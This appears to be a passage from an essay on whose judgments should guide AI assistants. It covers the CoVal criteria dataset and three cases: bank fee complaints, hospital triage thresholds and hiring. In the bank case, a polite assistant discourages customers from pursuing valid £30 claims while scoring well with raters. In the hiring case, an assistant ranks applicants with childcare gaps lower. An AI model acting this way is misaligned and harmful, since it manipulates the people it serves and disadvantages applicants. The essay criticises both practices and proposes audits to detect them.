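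The same study also collected people's reasons, which *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published as about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Participants wrote many of the criteria themselves. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for most prompts, but the researchers warn that it often reflects the group's dominant views. In a follow-up study, people preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, where chance would give 50%, so even detailed criteria leave much of a person's choice unexplained.

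The bank could use the method on a small scale by picking 200 customers at random, including some who have never complained. If it only wants to know what they think, this is a survey. To let them decide a question, the bank would have to state the question beforehand, say which answers the law allows, and commit to following the result.

### A bank, a hospital and a hiring team

Suppose the bank's assistant answers fee complaints politely and makes no false statements, but always mentions that most such charges turn out to be correct and that an investigation can take eight weeks. Of 1,000 customers with valid £30 claims, 300 give up, and the bank keeps £9,000. Handlers rated these replies highly because they reduced their workload, and customers rated them highly for courtesy.

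The argument for company control doesn't justify this. The bank may decide how its letters sound, but it owes these customers the money. Discouraging hopeless complaints to save everyone time is a fair aim, and the bank could test whether the wording does only that by having outside investigators review a random sample of the complaints that customers dropped. The wording is defensible if nearly all of them were hopeless. But if customers drop valid complaints just as often, the bank should change the wording, even if handlers prefer it and it gets higher satisfaction scores.

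The hospital's clinicians disagree about when its assistant should tell a patient to come in. Buyl and colleagues illustrate this kind of disagreement with a user who is tired and can't concentrate. A rater who prioritizes accuracy, one who prioritizes referring people to experts and one who prioritizes reducing anxiety would each choose a different reply. The three psychiatrists with different philosophies of care disagreed in a similar way.

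Part of it may concern facts, such as how likely a symptom is to signal an emergency. The rest concerns how to weigh two kinds of mistake. If a missed emergency is M times as bad as an unnecessary visit, and the chance of an emergency is p, the assistant should send the patient in when

p > 1 / (1 + M)

A clinician who sets M at 99 sends in everyone whose risk is above 1%. A colleague who sets it at 19 sends in only those whose risk is above 5%. They will disagree about a patient with a 3% risk, even if both accept that estimate. Sending in 100 such patients would catch three emergencies and cause 97 unnecessary visits.

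Clinicians can give good evidence about p, and the hospital should choose them for their knowledge and check their estimates against what happened to earlier patients. Their training doesn't determine what M should be. Patients live with both kinds of mistake, so a representative group of them has a claim to help set the threshold, within the limits of medical duty. Management has a claim too, because 97 unnecessary visits take staff away from other patients. If the hospital averages the clinicians' ratings instead, it sets M without anyone knowing its value.

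In the third case, a company tunes an assistant on its recruiters' choices between summaries of job applicants. The recruiters know what the work involves, and the company is entitled to decide whether it needs an accountant or an engineer. But the recruiters' ratings also favor applicants whose careers resemble their own. To detect this, the company could give the assistant 200 pairs of applications that are identical except that one includes a two-year break to care for a child. If the assistant ranks the application without the break first in 70% of pairs, someone has to explain why the break matters for the job.

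Public input only partly helps here. One prompt in *CoVal* comes from a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead and asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. Participants wanted the model to warn him about the law and challenge the stereotype. On average, they also favored both a clear moral objection and a neutral tone that didn't scold him. The shorter version of the criteria leaves out both, so a company that trained on it would lose the moral objection as well as the evidence that participants disagreed about it.

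Rejected applicants can't usually correct the assistant either, since they seldom learn why they failed and never become the employees who rate it. The company's performance records also leave them out, because they cover only people it hired. The company could ask outside specialists in the field to review a random sample of rejections without seeing the assistant's ranking, and decide beforehand what it will do if the specialists would have interviewed many of those applicants.
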